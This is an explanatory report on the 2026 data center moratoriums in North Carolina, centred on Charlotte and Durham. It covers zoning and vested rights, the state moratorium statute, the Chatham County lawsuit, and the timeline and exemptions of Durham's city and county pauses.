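# The 2026 data center moratoriums in Charlotte and Durham, North Carolina

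## What is a data center moratorium, and why did North Carolina see so many in 2026?

In May 2026 the city council of Durham, North Carolina, paused approvals of new data centers for 60 days. On June 8 the council of Charlotte, the state's largest city, adopted a 150-day pause. Both councils later extended their pauses. Durham's now runs to May 2027, according to WFAE's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas that have paused data* (2026), and Charlotte's ends no later than October 18, 2027, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

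A data center moratorium is a city or county's temporary halt on accepting or approving applications for data center development. Existing data centers keep running, and builders can continue projects approved earlier.

### What a data center is

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. When someone opens a video on a phone, the phone sends a request to one of these computers, called a server, which sends the video back. The computers give off a lot of heat, so the building also needs cooling equipment, and many sites have backup power for outages. Data centers are not new, but demand for computing power has grown because artificial intelligence often needs far more of it than older uses did.

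The buildings vary widely in size. In slides for a council committee on June 1, the City of Charlotte (2026) listed four projects then in the pipeline. American Tower, a Boston company, wanted to build an edge data center in east Charlotte, meaning a small site placed near its users to shorten response times. It would have up to 40,000 square feet and draw 3 megawatts (a megawatt, or MW, is one million watts). Digital Uptown, with 165,000 square feet and an expected capacity of 12 MW, is a colocation data center, whose owner rents space and power to several customers. The other two are hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that companies often build for cloud computing or AI. AREP Powerhouse covers about 1.25 million square feet and would draw 300 to 500 MW. Digital Moore's Chapel has 2.34 million square feet of data center space and an expected 400 MW.

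Central Pines Regional Council's *Defining Data Centers* (2026), a guide for local governments in the Raleigh and Durham area, compares the power use of a 300 MW facility running around the clock to that of roughly 250,000 American homes. At that rate, the American Tower site would use up to as much power as 2,500 homes. Power also increases faster than floor area. Between the American Tower building and Digital Moore's Chapel, floor area increases about 58 times and power about 133 times. Some AI facilities fit even more computing into less space, so square footage alone can be a poor guide to the load on the grid.

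Power demand at the largest data centers has also grown quickly. According to the Central Pines Regional Council, older hyperscale sites typically connected at 20 to 50 MW, while utilities now receive requests for campuses of 300 to 1,000 MW. A town that wrote its building rules a decade ago is unlikely to have planned for a campus that large.

### Building with and without a council vote

Cities divide their land into zoning districts and decide what owners may build in each. Charlotte and Durham each keep their zoning rules and their rules for building sites in a single code called a unified development ordinance, or UDO.

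Suppose a landowner has ten acres in an industrial district where the UDO allows data centers. She can build one by right, which means city staff check her plan against the rules and must approve it if it complies, without a council vote and even if neighbors or council members object.

If the same ten acres are in a district where the UDO allows only houses, the landowner has to ask the council for a rezoning, which it can refuse. To win votes, she may offer a specific site plan and accept limits on things like the building's height or the noise from its generators. If the council agrees to those terms, it grants a conditional zoning, and she must build what the plan shows. She also gains a vested right, which lets her finish the project under the rules in force when the council approved it, even if a later council changes the code.

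A data center moratorium temporarily stops staff from accepting by-right plans and rezoning requests for data centers. A landowner who already holds a vested right can continue building.

Charlotte had all of these cases at once. Digital Uptown was a by-right project, the two hyperscale campuses held vested rights from conditional rezonings in 2023 and 2025, and American Tower was partway through a rezoning. Many residents found the by-right route hard to accept. According to Axios' *City of Charlotte bans new data center construction for 150 days* (2026), companies could build data centers in many parts of the city, including next to homes, without any say from the council or the public.

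Durham had a different gap in its code, which had no category for data centers. Sara Young, who directs the joint city-county planning department, told county commissioners in August that many earlier sites had been submitted as light industrial, flex office or flex warehouse space, Indy Week reported. Young said the department had no record that some of them had become data centers.

### The pauses before May 2026

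At least 93 data centers operate in North Carolina, and companies have announced more than 20 new projects there since the start of 2025. Carolina Public Press (2026) published both counts in June without naming a source, so they are best treated as rough figures.

Local moratoriums in North Carolina began with cryptocurrency mines, which are warehouses of computers that earn digital currency by running calculations nonstop. In 2023 several western counties, including Buncombe, Cherokee, Henderson and Madison, paused new mines after complaints that were mainly about noise and electricity use. *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory that runs to the end of April, traces what followed. Henderson County wrote permit rules for mines, and McDowell County banned them. Cherokee County let its pause lapse, and a mine there has since switched to AI work. Clay County went furthest. It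 replaced its temporary pause on mining with a permanent ban, and in January 2026 it also banned commercial data centers, including any with a peak demand of 2 MW or more.

The number of moratoriums aimed at data centers themselves grew over the following four months. The table is based on the same inventory and on Charlotte's June slides.

| Place | Date of vote | Length | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
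| Gates County | December 2025 | 1 year | Word that developers were exploring the northeast of the state |
| Canton | February 11, 2026 | 1 year | Inquiries about a former paper mill site |
| Chatham County | February 11 | 1 year | Plans for a large site in Moncure |
| Kings Mountain | February 24 | 182 days | Numerous inquiries from developers |
| Brevard | March 16 | 90 days | Past inquiries, no active project |
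| Boone | March 23 | 1 year | Public concern over water and infrastructure |
| Wendell | April 13 | To December 31, 2026 | No applications, but no rules either |
| Apex | April 14 | 1 year | A proposal that its developer withdrew after residents objected |
| Clyde | April 16 | 1 year | Concern across the region, no inquiries in town |
| Rowan County | April 20 | 1 year | A project of about 400 acres on Long Ferry Road |
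| Orange County | April 21 | 1 year | A staff study that commissioners requested in March |
| Swain County | April 21 | 1 year | A March meeting that drew about 140 residents |

Charlotte's staff dated the Gates County vote to June 2025, but the inventory dates it to December 17. Axios (2026) still counted it among the pauses of "recent weeks" in late February, which fits December much better. Charlotte's list omits Clyde, though Smoky Mountain News' *Clyde enacts moratorium as broader data center fight builds* quotes the text of the town's moratorium.

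### Why so many places acted at once

A specific project prompted only three of the twelve pauses in the table, those in Apex, Chatham County and Rowan County. Elsewhere, officials were responding to inquiries, residents' worries or what was happening nearby.

Charlotte's staff listed twelve local governments that had adopted a pause, including Durham, and found that none had defined "data center" in its code beforehand. Without a definition, a town has no standards for the noise, water use or location of such a building, and its staff must fit an application into whatever category comes closest. Even Kings Mountain's unified development ordinance, written in 2021, had nothing on data centers.

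Officials gave this reason even where nobody had proposed a data center. Hillsborough, a town of just under 10,000 people near Durham, adopted a two-month pause although it had received no requests and nobody spoke at the public hearing. Mayor Mark Bell told Carolina Public Press that the town's water and sewer systems could not support a hyperscale site. Boiling Spring Lakes, on the coast, adopted a year-long pause on the same day as Charlotte, also with no project proposed. Town manager Gordon Hargrove described the pause as a chance to decide "if and how we want them."

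Charlotte was the exception because it did define data centers. Its definition covers telephone switching systems, cloud storage and server farms and sets no limit on size, so a 3 MW building and a 400 MW campus are classified the same way.

State law probably added to the pressure. Many local officials believe that a 2024 limit on down-zoning, which means cutting the uses or density allowed on a piece of land, prevents them from removing data centers from the list of permitted uses. They could still adopt a pause quickly.

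Residents across the state also organized Facebook groups, petitions and protests, most often over electricity, water and noise, as Carolina Journal's *local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* describes. In Davie County, where commissioners unanimously adopted a one-year pause, opponents filled the room in orange "Davie Against Data" T-shirts. WHQR (2026) reported that one commissioner, Mark Jones, objected that a 600-acre industrial campus of any kind was too big for a small rural county.

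Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, told Carolina Public Press that a moratorium signals to data center companies and other employers alike that an area is "closed for business."

### From summer to December 2026

The pace picked up after Charlotte's vote. By early September, 14 counties and 20 municipalities had pauses, up from 11 and 17 a month before, according to a North State Journal count relayed by a recruiting firm's blog (TradesmenUp, 2026). Some of the newer pauses were much longer. Surry County commissioners voted for a two-year pause in July (Diaz, 2026, *Surry County enacts two-year data center development moratorium*), and Yadkin County did the same in August. Mount Airy, a city in Surry County, chose only 60 days (WFDD, 2026, *Mount Airy joins growing list of communities pausing data center development*). In late August, Durham County adopted a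 nine-month pause that ends at the same time as the city of Durham's.

North Carolina's moratoriums were part of a national pattern. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). But North Carolina, Georgia and Illinois stood out in a National League of Cities tracker described in *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (Route Fifty, 2026).

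Three more of the state's larger communities acted between August and October. Greensboro's council voted 8–0 on August 18, with one recusal, for a 180-day pause that runs to February 14, 2027, according to TradesmenUp. The pause covers only facilities that draw more than 10 MW. A 3 MW building like American Tower's could go ahead in Greensboro, but Clay County's ban would rule it out. On December 2, *Greensboro considers expanding data center moratorium* (Moody, 2026) reported a proposal to extend the pause to all data centers for another six months.

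Cary, a large suburb of Raleigh, unanimously adopted an 18-month pause on August 27, according to ABC11's *Cary approves temporary pause on data center development* (2026). Its council plans to decide on new rules by February 2028.

The city council in Raleigh, the state capital, adopted a six-month moratorium on October 6, 2026, for major data centers only. The vote was 7–1, according to DoRaleigh's *Raleigh City Council Recap October 6, 2026* (2026), which took the tally from the local group Livable Raleigh. Community organizations had asked for 32 months, as Rivadeneira (2026) reported in *Concejo Municipal de Raleigh frena por seis meses un proyecto de centro*. WFAE's article on Durham County's August vote lists Raleigh's pause as already in force, but that line must be a later addition, because the City of Raleigh's *City Council to Hold Public Hearing on Temporary Moratorium for Data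 Center* (2026), a notice from September 24, still describes the measure as a draft. The council plans its final vote on permanent rules for April 6, 2027, the day the pause runs out.

These pauses leave some areas uncovered, partly because a county and its towns can make separate choices. While Rowan County paused, its county seat, Salisbury, changed its code in June to let developers apply to build data centers there, with limits on size, noise and water use. Two projects in Yadkinville are also moving ahead despite Yadkin County's two-year pause, according to *Yadkinville data center projects not affected by county moratorium* (Laissle, 2026).

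Other local governments considered a moratorium but decided against it over legal concerns. The developer of the Moncure site had sued Chatham County in April, arguing that the county's moratorium was unlawful and did not apply to the project. In Forsyth County, a proposed moratorium failed around the end of September after the county attorney warned of legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). Officials in Sanford and Lee County feared a "legal quagmire" and updated their rules for data center proposals instead.

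## When does North Carolina law let a city pause development?

Whether a pause survives a legal challenge depends mainly on section 160D-107 of the state's General Statutes. The law lets a city or county pause development for as long as it reasonably needs to deal with a specific problem. The council or county board must usually give public notice and hold a hearing first, and it must put its reasons in writing. The state legislature first passed these rules in 2005.

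### What a council can pause, and for how long

The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* allows a local government to pause any development approval that the law requires. These approvals include zoning permits, site plan approvals, building permits and special use permits, which a board grants to a particular project after hearing evidence. Rezonings are not development approvals, but a council can refuse them without a moratorium.

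The main exception protects housing but not data centers. A city cannot pause development to write new plans or rules for homes. Adam Lovelady, in the UNC School of Government's *Hit the Pause Button*, reads this as limiting the city's reasons for a pause, so a town without enough water or sewer capacity could probably still pause all building, including homes.

State law sets no maximum length for a pause, though Durham has its own 12-month cap. The length must be reasonable for the problem, and the pause cannot last longer than the city needs to solve it. In a 2008 survey by the UNC School of Government, nearly 20 percent of the cities and counties that responded had adopted a moratorium in the previous three years. Most of those pauses were short, typically six months, and the most common reason was to write rules for a particular land use. Many of the 2026 data center pauses have the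 same purpose but last twice as long.

The US Constitution can also allow long pauses. In 2002, in a case about moratoriums that had blocked building near Lake Tahoe for 32 months, the US Supreme Court ruled that a temporary halt is not automatically a taking of property that requires compensation. Courts weigh the facts of each case, including the cost to the owner and what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing. The Court added that a pause of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. Charlotte's could last up to about 16 months.

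### Notice and hearing

For a pause of 60 days or less, the city council must hold one hearing and publish a newspaper notice at least seven days before it. For a longer pause, the council must follow the procedure for ordinary zoning changes. That requires two notices in separate calendar weeks, the first 10 to 25 days before the hearing, according to a 2023 summary by David Owens of the UNC School of Government.

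Extensions count toward a pause's total length. Durham's first pause was exactly 60 days, so the city could adopt it under the lighter notice requirements, but any extension required the fuller procedure. Charlotte's 150-day pause required the fuller procedure from the start.

A council can skip the hearing if there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety. In the statute, that exception appears only in the sentence about pauses of 60 days or less, but both School of Government guides apply it to moratoriums in general.

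### The written reasons, and the test for more time

A city adopts a moratorium as an ordinance, which is a local law, and the ordinance must contain four statements:

1. The problems that make the pause necessary, the alternatives that the council considered, and why those alternatives were not good enough.
2. The approvals that the pause covers, and how stopping them will help.
3. The end date, and why the council needs that much time.
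4. What the city will do during the pause, and on what schedule.

The requirement to address alternatives is easy to neglect. For example, if a council worried about by-right data centers considered requiring a special use permit for each one but chose a pause instead, it has to explain why in the ordinance.

The schedule also matters if the council wants to extend the pause. It can do so only if the city has taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it promised in the original ordinance, and only if new facts and conditions justify the extension. A city would have trouble meeting this test if it promised draft rules by September and never started on them, or if it did all its work on time but had no new facts to cite. The extension also needs its own version of the four statements, including an account of the new facts. The statute doesn't define a new fact, so it is debatable whether,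 for example, a study that turned out to be harder than expected would count.

### Which projects escape a pause

A moratorium does not apply to a project that already has a valid building permit, or to one whose special use permit application the city has accepted as complete. It also does not apply to development in a site-specific vesting plan, a detailed plan that gives the owner a vested right once the city approves it. Subdivision plats, the maps that divide land into lots, can go ahead if staff accepted them for review before the council called the hearing. A developer who has spent substantial sums in good faith, relying on a valid approval, is also exempt. The city can override these exemptions if there is an imminent threat to public health or safety.

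The list does not include complete applications for ordinary by-right projects, which the last sentence of subsection (c) covers separately. If the developer filed a complete application before the pause took effect, permit choice applies "when permit processing resumes." Permit choice is the North Carolina rule that lets an applicant choose the old rules if they change while her application is pending. The city does not process the application during the pause, but afterward the developer can still have it judged by the rules in force when she filed.

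Suppose the landowner with ten industrial acres wants to build a 20 MW data center there by right. On March 2, her city council tells staff to advertise a hearing on a one-year pause. The notices run on March 9 and March 16, and the council holds the hearing and adopts the pause on March 23. How the pause affects her project depends on what she has already done.

| By March 23 she has... | Result |
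|---|---|
| Spent $3 million on engineers, with no approval and no application | She waits, and the new rules apply |
| Filed a complete site plan on March 20 | She waits, then chooses the old or new rules |
| Filed a site plan on March 20 without required drawings, which she adds on April 2 | She waits, and the new rules apply |
| Filed a subdivision plat that staff accepted on February 27 | Review of the plat continues, though the building may have to wait |
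| Filed a complete subdivision plat that staff accepted on March 10 | She waits, then chooses the old or new rules for the plat |
| Received a building permit on March 16 | She can build |
| Received a grading permit for the data center in January and spent $3 million on the work | She can probably continue, if the spending was substantial and in good faith |

The $3 million helps her only if she spent it in reliance on an approval. Even then, she might have to argue that the amount was "substantial," since the statute gives no figure. Her good faith could also be in doubt if she rushed to spend the money after hearing about the pause.

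Filing on March 20 delays her by a year but can save the project. If the city uses the pause to require 500 feet between a data center and the nearest home, and her land is too narrow for that, a complete application still lets her build under the old rules. She would lose that choice if the drawings were missing, because the state Court of Appeals ruled in a 2022 case from Ashe County that permit choice covers only applications that were complete when the moratorium began.

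The plat has an earlier deadline because its exemption depends on when the council called the hearing. The statute does not define that moment either. Owens thinks it is probably when the council authorizes staff to advertise the hearing, which here would be March 2.

This creates a problem for councils. By advertising a hearing, a council also warns developers that they have a few weeks left to file.

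### Going to court

Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a court to block it. The court must schedule an expedited hearing, and any appeal also gets priority. The city or county has to show that it followed the required procedure, whereas normally the person who sues has to prove that the government broke the law.

The sentence on this burden is badly drafted. It refers to the procedural requirements of "this subsection," but that subsection covers court review and contains no procedure for a council to follow. Both School of Government guides take the phrase to mean the statute's rules for adopting a moratorium. It is less clear whether the city must also prove that the length of its pause was reasonable.

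### Eco TIP West's lawsuit against Chatham County

Eco TIP West, a land developer, sued Chatham County on April 23 over its one-year pause. The pause covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines in unincorporated areas, according to an announcement by Chatham County (2026). Most of the detailed history comes from Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), which gives only the company's side.

The company owns more than 400 acres in Moncure, in an area the state and county have promoted for heavy industry. It plans to build a data center of about 750 MW there, partly for cryptocurrency mining. In October 2025 the company needed proof of its zoning to keep its place in the queue for power from Duke Energy, the local utility. Its lawyer told the county attorney that the deadline was 5:30 p.m. on October 29. That day the county issued a "Zoning Interpretation," and the next day it added a letter confirming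 that the company could build a data center by right because public water and sewer service was available.

At the start of a meeting on January 20, the commissioners added a discussion of a moratorium to their agenda. The county manager first suggested six to eight months, and the commissioners settled on a year. When asked about legal risks, the manager said that the county had no active applications or projects that the pause could affect. The company says this was incorrect because the manager had known about its project since October.

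At the hearing on February 11, twelve people spoke in favor of the pause and four against. Kirk Bradley, the company's manager, spoke against it and told the commissioners that the company had spent more than $11.3 million on the project and was exempt. The company had filed a site plan at 3:09 that afternoon. The commissioners adopted the pause unanimously without discussing the exemption. A week later, a county planner took the site plan off the agenda of the board that was due to review it.

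The company asked again in writing in March. The county attorney replied that the planning department had reviewed its documents and decided that the project was not exempt. The passage the company quotes includes no reasons.

### The company's claims

The company's best procedural argument against the moratorium as a whole appears to be that the county didn't adequately address alternatives in the ordinance. The statute requires the county to describe the alternatives it considered and explain why they fell short, and the county has the burden of showing that it did so. In the ordinance, the county wrote only that it had looked for alternatives and found none.

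The company also makes a weaker argument, that the county paused "new zoning regulation" instead of development approvals. In the full sentence, which the company quotes later in its complaint, the pause expires on February 11, 2027, or on approval of new zoning regulations. The phrase makes more sense as part of the end date, and another section of the ordinance applies the pause to all development approvals.

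The length of the pause is also at issue. County staff planned four months of study, followed by six to eight months to change the zoning code, but the company says the county could change the code in less than 90 days. The company also says that worries about electricity and water supply cannot justify a pause because the county has no power over either. Even if that is right, the county's findings also covered noise, pollution, greenhouse gas emissions, electronic waste and gaps in the zoning code, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*.

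State law forbids local governments from even initiating a down-zoning without the written consent of the affected owners. The company argues that the county broke this law when it adopted a pause in order to end the by-right status of data centers. But the pause did not change the list of permitted uses. If planning stricter rules made a pause illegal, local governments could rarely use moratoriums for their most common purpose. The company responds that a county may pause development only to write lawful rules, and that the planned rules would be unlawful.

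The company bases its claim to an exemption on its permits and spending. It argues that the October zoning documents were a permit that gave it a vested right immediately, with no spending required. The county had given the documents a permit number but titled them an interpretation. The company also lists 21 other local and state approvals, for work such as demolition, grading, water lines and a sound wall, and says it spent the $11.3 million in reliance on its approvals.

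Those 21 approvals date from 2022 and 2023, while Duke Energy's study of the data center's power supply dates from January 2025. So a court might ask whether the company was already preparing for a data center in 2022, as it says, or was preparing an industrial site for any large tenant.

The company also claims permit choice because it filed its site plan a few hours before the vote. But it filed with the county's Appearance Commission, which the company itself says could not reject the plan or require changes. The company says that county staff told it to file there and called the review a required permit. It also argues that it can choose the old rules now, before the pause ends, because the general permit choice law does not make applicants wait for a rule change. This argument is hard to reconcile with the last sentence of subsection (c), under which permit choice applies when processing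 resumes. The UNC School of Government also reads that sentence as suspending the application until then.

Finally, the company wants damages for an alleged violation of its constitutional property rights, and its legal fees. State law requires courts to award fees against a city or county that broke an unambiguous limit on its authority or violated the permit choice rules. A city can therefore owe a developer's legal fees for an unlawful pause even if the developer wins no damages.

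### The county's answer and the ruling

The county had not filed a formal response when the North State Journal published *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium*, about a week after the company sued. On its web page *Data Center Moratorium*, the county defends the pause by saying that large data centers can strain infrastructure, water and energy supplies, and that it wants to study their effects and suitable standards before it permits any.

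By mid-September a state judge had ruled for the company, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. In its summary, however, Law360 describes the judge as having rejected the moratorium. A ruling that the pause was invalid would free every developer in the county, while an exemption would free only this project. The exemption is the safer reading, since Law360 probably wouldn't have headlined one developer's exemption if the judge had struck down the whole pause.

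The campaign against data centers in Chatham continued after the ruling. On October 28, county leaders and environmental activists called on Governor Josh Stein to impose a statewide moratorium (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). The speakers included Amanda Robertson, who chairs the county board. Stein would need another legal authority, because G.S. 160D-107 gives only local governments the power to pause development.

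### What the ruling means for Charlotte and Durham

The decision does not bind judges in Charlotte or Durham because it came from a trial judge. In North Carolina, only the state's appeals courts set precedents that trial judges must follow. Developers' lawyers can still cite the decision as an example.

How much the exemption would help other developers depends on the judge's grounds. If it is based on the company's approvals and its $11.3 million in spending, it helps only developers with a similar history of permits and spending. If it is based on the October zoning documents alone, more projects could benefit, because a letter confirming the zoning is much easier to get than a building permit. In that case, both cities would have to check which landowners held such letters before the pause.

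If the judge instead found the county's written statements inadequate, the ruling would have little effect on Charlotte and Durham. A court would judge each city's ordinance on its own wording, and an ordinance that properly described the council's alternatives would not have the same defect as Chatham's.

An exemption would also leave open whether new limits on data centers count as down-zoning. The case could not test an extension either, because Chatham's pause was still in its first year. Charlotte's and Durham's pauses have both run past their original terms, so a developer who sued either city now could also ask whether the city had taken the steps it promised and what new facts justified the extra time.

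## How did Durham's proposed two-year pause become 60 days, then a year?

In April 2026, Durham city council member Nate Baker proposed a two-year pause. The city's development code limited any pause to a year and required an advisory board to review one longer than 60 days. The board had not reviewed Baker's proposal, so the council adopted a 60-day pause on May 4, then extended it to a year in June. Durham County, which has its own elected board but shares the city's code and planning staff, did not adopt a pause until August 24, and it exempted smaller data centers.

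### The two-year proposal

Baker's proposal covered data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mines. City staff would have used the two years to study their effects and write rules for them. A two-year pause would have been the longest in the state at the time, according to Sound Rivers' *Unanimous vote for Durham data center moratorium* (2026). At a work session in late April, Baker presented the pause as a way to act "before it becomes a problem here in our city," Indy Week reported. The council did not discuss the idea that day, but Mayor Leo Williams indicated support.

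Community Land and Power, a local housing and environmental justice group, led the campaign. Its founder, Leslie St Dre, wanted the "longest and strongest" pause Durham could pass. The group helped create the Stop Data Centers in Durham Coalition, whose members include environmental groups such as Clean Water NC and Sound Rivers, the Durham Art Guild, and a chapter of Jewish Voice for Peace.

Supporters wanted a pause for very different reasons. St Dre spoke about AI's effects on mental health and the economy, and about immigration agents' use of data. Charla Rios, an artist, worried about water use during a drought and about Duke Energy's proposed rate increase. Bonita Green, who leads a community development group in the Merrick-Moore neighborhood, said residents already lived with noise from Interstate 885 and did not want more. A zoning code can address Green's concern fairly directly,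 by limiting noise or requiring distance from homes, but it has little power over how companies or government agencies use their computers.

St Dre's petition *Stop Data Centers & Crypto Mining in Durham!* asked for a longer pause of 32 months and called this the state's maximum, but state law sets no maximum. The number probably comes from the Lake Tahoe case, but the US Supreme Court did not set 32 months as a limit.

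### The May 4 hearing

Indy Week reported that about 40 residents came to city hall to support the pause. Samantha Krop, who advocates for the Neuse River as Sound Rivers' Neuse Riverkeeper, said more than 40 people spoke and nobody opposed a moratorium. Krop herself spoke in favor, but Indy Week doesn't mention any opponents either.

Andrea Cazales, a nurse, argued that a city known for medicine should prevent harm. Gabriella Lott, a real estate analyst, said data centers would take land and resources the city needed for affordable housing and economic development. Krop heard a similar objection from council members who usually favor development but would rather see housing on the land.

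Many supporters were disappointed because the city had cut the proposed pause to 60 days shortly before the vote. Mary "Mimi" Kessler, a retiree active on housing and development issues, called it "window dressing" and said the pause should last forever. Council member Shanetta Burris said 60 days felt like 60 seconds.

The council adopted the pause unanimously, and every member supported looking for a way to extend it. Baker said the 60 days would allow time to write a stronger ordinance, but still wanted a pause of at least 24 months for hyperscale data centers.

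### The two rules in Durham's code

Accounts differ on why the pause was shortened. Indy Week reported that it was cut to 60 days because the Planning Commission had not reviewed the proposal. Krop said that planning staff realized on the day of the hearing that the UDO limited moratoriums to 12 months. City Attorney Kimberly Rehberg also cited the 12-month limit.

Both rules help explain the 60-day pause. The 12-month limit ruled out Baker's 24 months but would still have allowed a one-year pause like the one in Apex. The council could not adopt a pause that long on May 4 because the Planning Commission had not reviewed the proposal.

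The City of Durham's published UDO text, which predates the June changes, provides for a short-term moratorium of 60 days or fewer and a longer one of "61 days to a year." A two-year pause fits neither category, so Rehberg's reading seems right, although the limit comes only from how the text defines these categories. The paragraph on duration contains no number and, much like state law, requires only that a pause be reasonable and no longer than necessary.

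The text is less explicit about the review requirement. It waives Planning Commission review for a short-term pause, but for a longer one it refers to the procedure for expedited hearings on code amendments without mentioning the commission. A later memo from planning staff strongly suggests that longer pauses required the commission's review. Hoodline's *Durham County Vote On 12‑Month Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that staff described the review of pauses longer than 60 days as a UDO requirement and proposed deleting it.

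The council had to get the commission's advice before acting on the pause, but the commission could not have vetoed it. Durham County's *Durham Planning Commission* describes the commission as a 14-member board of residents, appointed by the city council and the county commissioners, that makes recommendations on zoning changes.

Like state law, the UDO allowed an emergency moratorium with almost none of the usual procedure. One would have been hard to justify because Baker described data centers as a problem that had not yet reached the city.

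Another provision addresses the risk that developers will rush to file when they hear about a hearing. Once Durham's council passes a resolution calling a hearing, the city may stop accepting and reviewing applications. The UDO defines this resolution as the "call for public hearing," a term that state law leaves undefined. But the state's moratorium statute gives the city no matching power to stop applications before the council adopts the pause. If the city turned away a complete application between the resolution and the vote, the developer could argue that she should still be able to choose the old rules.

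### The June extension

The first pause would have run out in early July. On June 3, a joint city-county planning committee reviewed an amendment to the UDO's moratorium rules, according to *Durham Joint City County Planning Committee (JCCPC)* (2026), a summary by Govly, a service that tracks government meetings. The amendment would let either government adopt a longer pause without going to the Planning Commission and would remove the one-year limit. The commission recommended the amendment, according to Govly.

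The city council extended the pause on June 15. It also removed the one-year limit from the city's rules, according to *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption* by the Haw River Assembly, a group that works to protect the river.

The June decision appears to have extended the pause to twelve months from the first vote on May 4, adding about ten months to the original 60 days. Both the Haw River Assembly and WFAE give May 2027 as the end. Govly's *Durham City Council Meeting June 15, 2026* (2026), however, describes an extension "for 12 months," which would take the pause into the summer of 2027.

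The extended pause would therefore also have fit within the old one-year limit. The more useful change for the June vote was the end of mandatory Planning Commission review. Removing the limit will matter in May 2027, when the council could extend the pause again and reach the 24 months Baker wanted. The council would still have to meet state law's requirements for an extension, including new facts.

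The June extension had to meet the same test only six weeks after the first vote. A change in the city's procedure for adopting pauses is not clearly a new fact about data centers. The drought might be a better justification, because a worsening water shortage is at least a change in conditions relevant to a large new water user. Durham residents have been under Stage 2 water restrictions since June, according to the Haw River Assembly. If a developer sued, the city would need to have stated such a reason in the ordinance.

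### What the city's pause covers

The pause stops development approvals for data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mines. It has no minimum size, so it covers small edge data centers as well as hyperscale campuses. Indy Week reported in August that the city exempted small server rooms and equipment that are secondary to another permitted use of the property. A hospital, for example, could still install servers to run its own records system.

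In the May ordinance, the council cited the large amounts of electricity, land and water that data centers need, along with their noise, pollutants and greenhouse gas emissions. It said the city needed time to develop zoning standards and ways to reduce the harm.

The council does not appear to have been responding to a particular project. In April, Indy Week quoted a memo from Baker about a recent increase in inquiries and potential applications in Durham. In May, citing a city memo, the paper reported that the increase was in nearby counties and could spread to Durham. The May version fits better with Baker's description of the pause as a precaution. Even so, the city could have missed a project filed under another category, such as light industrial.

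After the city adopted its pause, the planning department began asking applicants whether they would use a property as a data center. Sara Young, the planning director, acknowledged that people could still lie or leave the answer out. The city or county might be able to act against someone who later converts a building into a data center, depending on the rules Durham adopts.

### Why the county acted later

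County commissioners discussed their own pause on May 4, a few hours before the city council voted. Nida Allam, the board's vice chair, had asked for the discussion and hoped the city could join the county in a 12-month pause. Commissioner Stephen Valentine wanted to act as soon as possible. But the board first asked staff about existing data centers and their resource use, pollution and possible tax revenue. County Manager Claudia Hager aimed to return with answers by June.

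The county had to change its moratorium rules separately because the two governments share the UDO but each adopts amendments for its own area. The Durham City-County Planning Department's *Durham Unified Development Ordinance* lists different dates for the city's and county's latest amendments.

The commissioners unanimously changed the rules on June 22. Hoodline, in a preview written with AI assistance, wrongly reported that a vote on a 12-month pause was expected that night. Board chair Mike Lee opened the hearing by explaining that it concerned only the UDO and that the board could vote on a pause on July 13 at the earliest, Indy Week reported. The board voted on the pause six weeks after July 13. It's unclear why, though the exemptions may have taken time to work out.

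The rules prevented the county from adopting a long pause in May, but they don't explain why it had no pause until late August, because the UDO let it adopt a 60-day pause without Planning Commission review, as the city had done. For 16 weeks after the city's first vote, developers could still apply to build data centers on land under county zoning. Anyone who filed a complete application in that period could later ask for a decision under the old rules.

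The board chose nine months so that its pause would end at the same time as the city's, according to Govly's *Durham BOCC Regular Session August 24, 2026* (2026). The Haw River Assembly criticized the county's pause for being shorter than the city's, but it is shorter because it started later. Both governments have until May 2027 to write new rules.

### The exemption for smaller data centers

More than 60 people spoke at the August 24 hearing, and the meeting lasted until 11:49 p.m., according to Durham County's *Board of County Commissioners Regular Session Highlights from August 24, 2026* (2026). Most of the argument was about whether to exempt data centers under 100,000 square feet. Indy Week reported that the only two speakers who favored the exemptions were Scott Levitan, the outgoing president of the Research Triangle Foundation, and Ramsay Ritchie of the Durham Chamber of Commerce.

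The foundation represents Research Triangle Park (RTP), a large business and research park. Much of it lies in Durham County but outside the city, so the county's zoning applies there. The park has nearly 400 companies, many of which depend heavily on data processing. A speaker for these companies said they had 55,000 employees and asked the board to pass the moratorium "as written," according to ABC11's *Durham County leaders weigh data center moratorium with exemptions through 2027* (2026).

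The board had considered stopping all data centers. Deputy County Manager Maurice Jones (2026) explains in *From the Desk to the County Manager, August 28, 2026* that there was concern about the effect on companies that wanted to build or expand smaller ones, especially around RTP and Treyburn Corporate Park. Supporters of the exemptions also told the board that the exemptions would help a narrow group of companies already developing new campuses. State law would protect any of those projects with a valid building permit even without a local exemption, so the exemption matters most to companies that had plans but no permit.

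The tax office confirmed 14 data centers in the county, most of them in RTP and all but one dating from before 2000. Jones estimates there are 15 to 20. Only three of the confirmed sites exceed 100,000 square feet, including Dell's, at about 293,000, and one owned by the data center company CyrusOne, at 242,000. The agricultural company Syngenta has one of around 3,000 square feet. A complete halt would have stopped companies from building small facilities like Syngenta's as well as hyperscale campuses.

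Besides meeting the size limit, an exempt data center must use closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same water repeatedly, and backup power that does not run on diesel. Jones's letter leaves out these two conditions, which makes the exemption sound broader than it is. Because data centers usually use diesel generators for backup, the ban on diesel could rule out some projects that easily meet the size limit.

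| | City of Durham | Durham County |
|---|---|---|
| First adopted | May 4, 2026 | August 24, 2026 |
| Vote | Unanimous | 4–1 |
| Extended | June 15, 2026 | No |
| Ends | May 2027 | May 2027 |
| Covers | Data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mines | New and expanded data centers |
| Exempts | Small server rooms and equipment secondary to another permitted use | Data centers up to 100,000 square feet with closed-loop cooling and non-diesel backup power |

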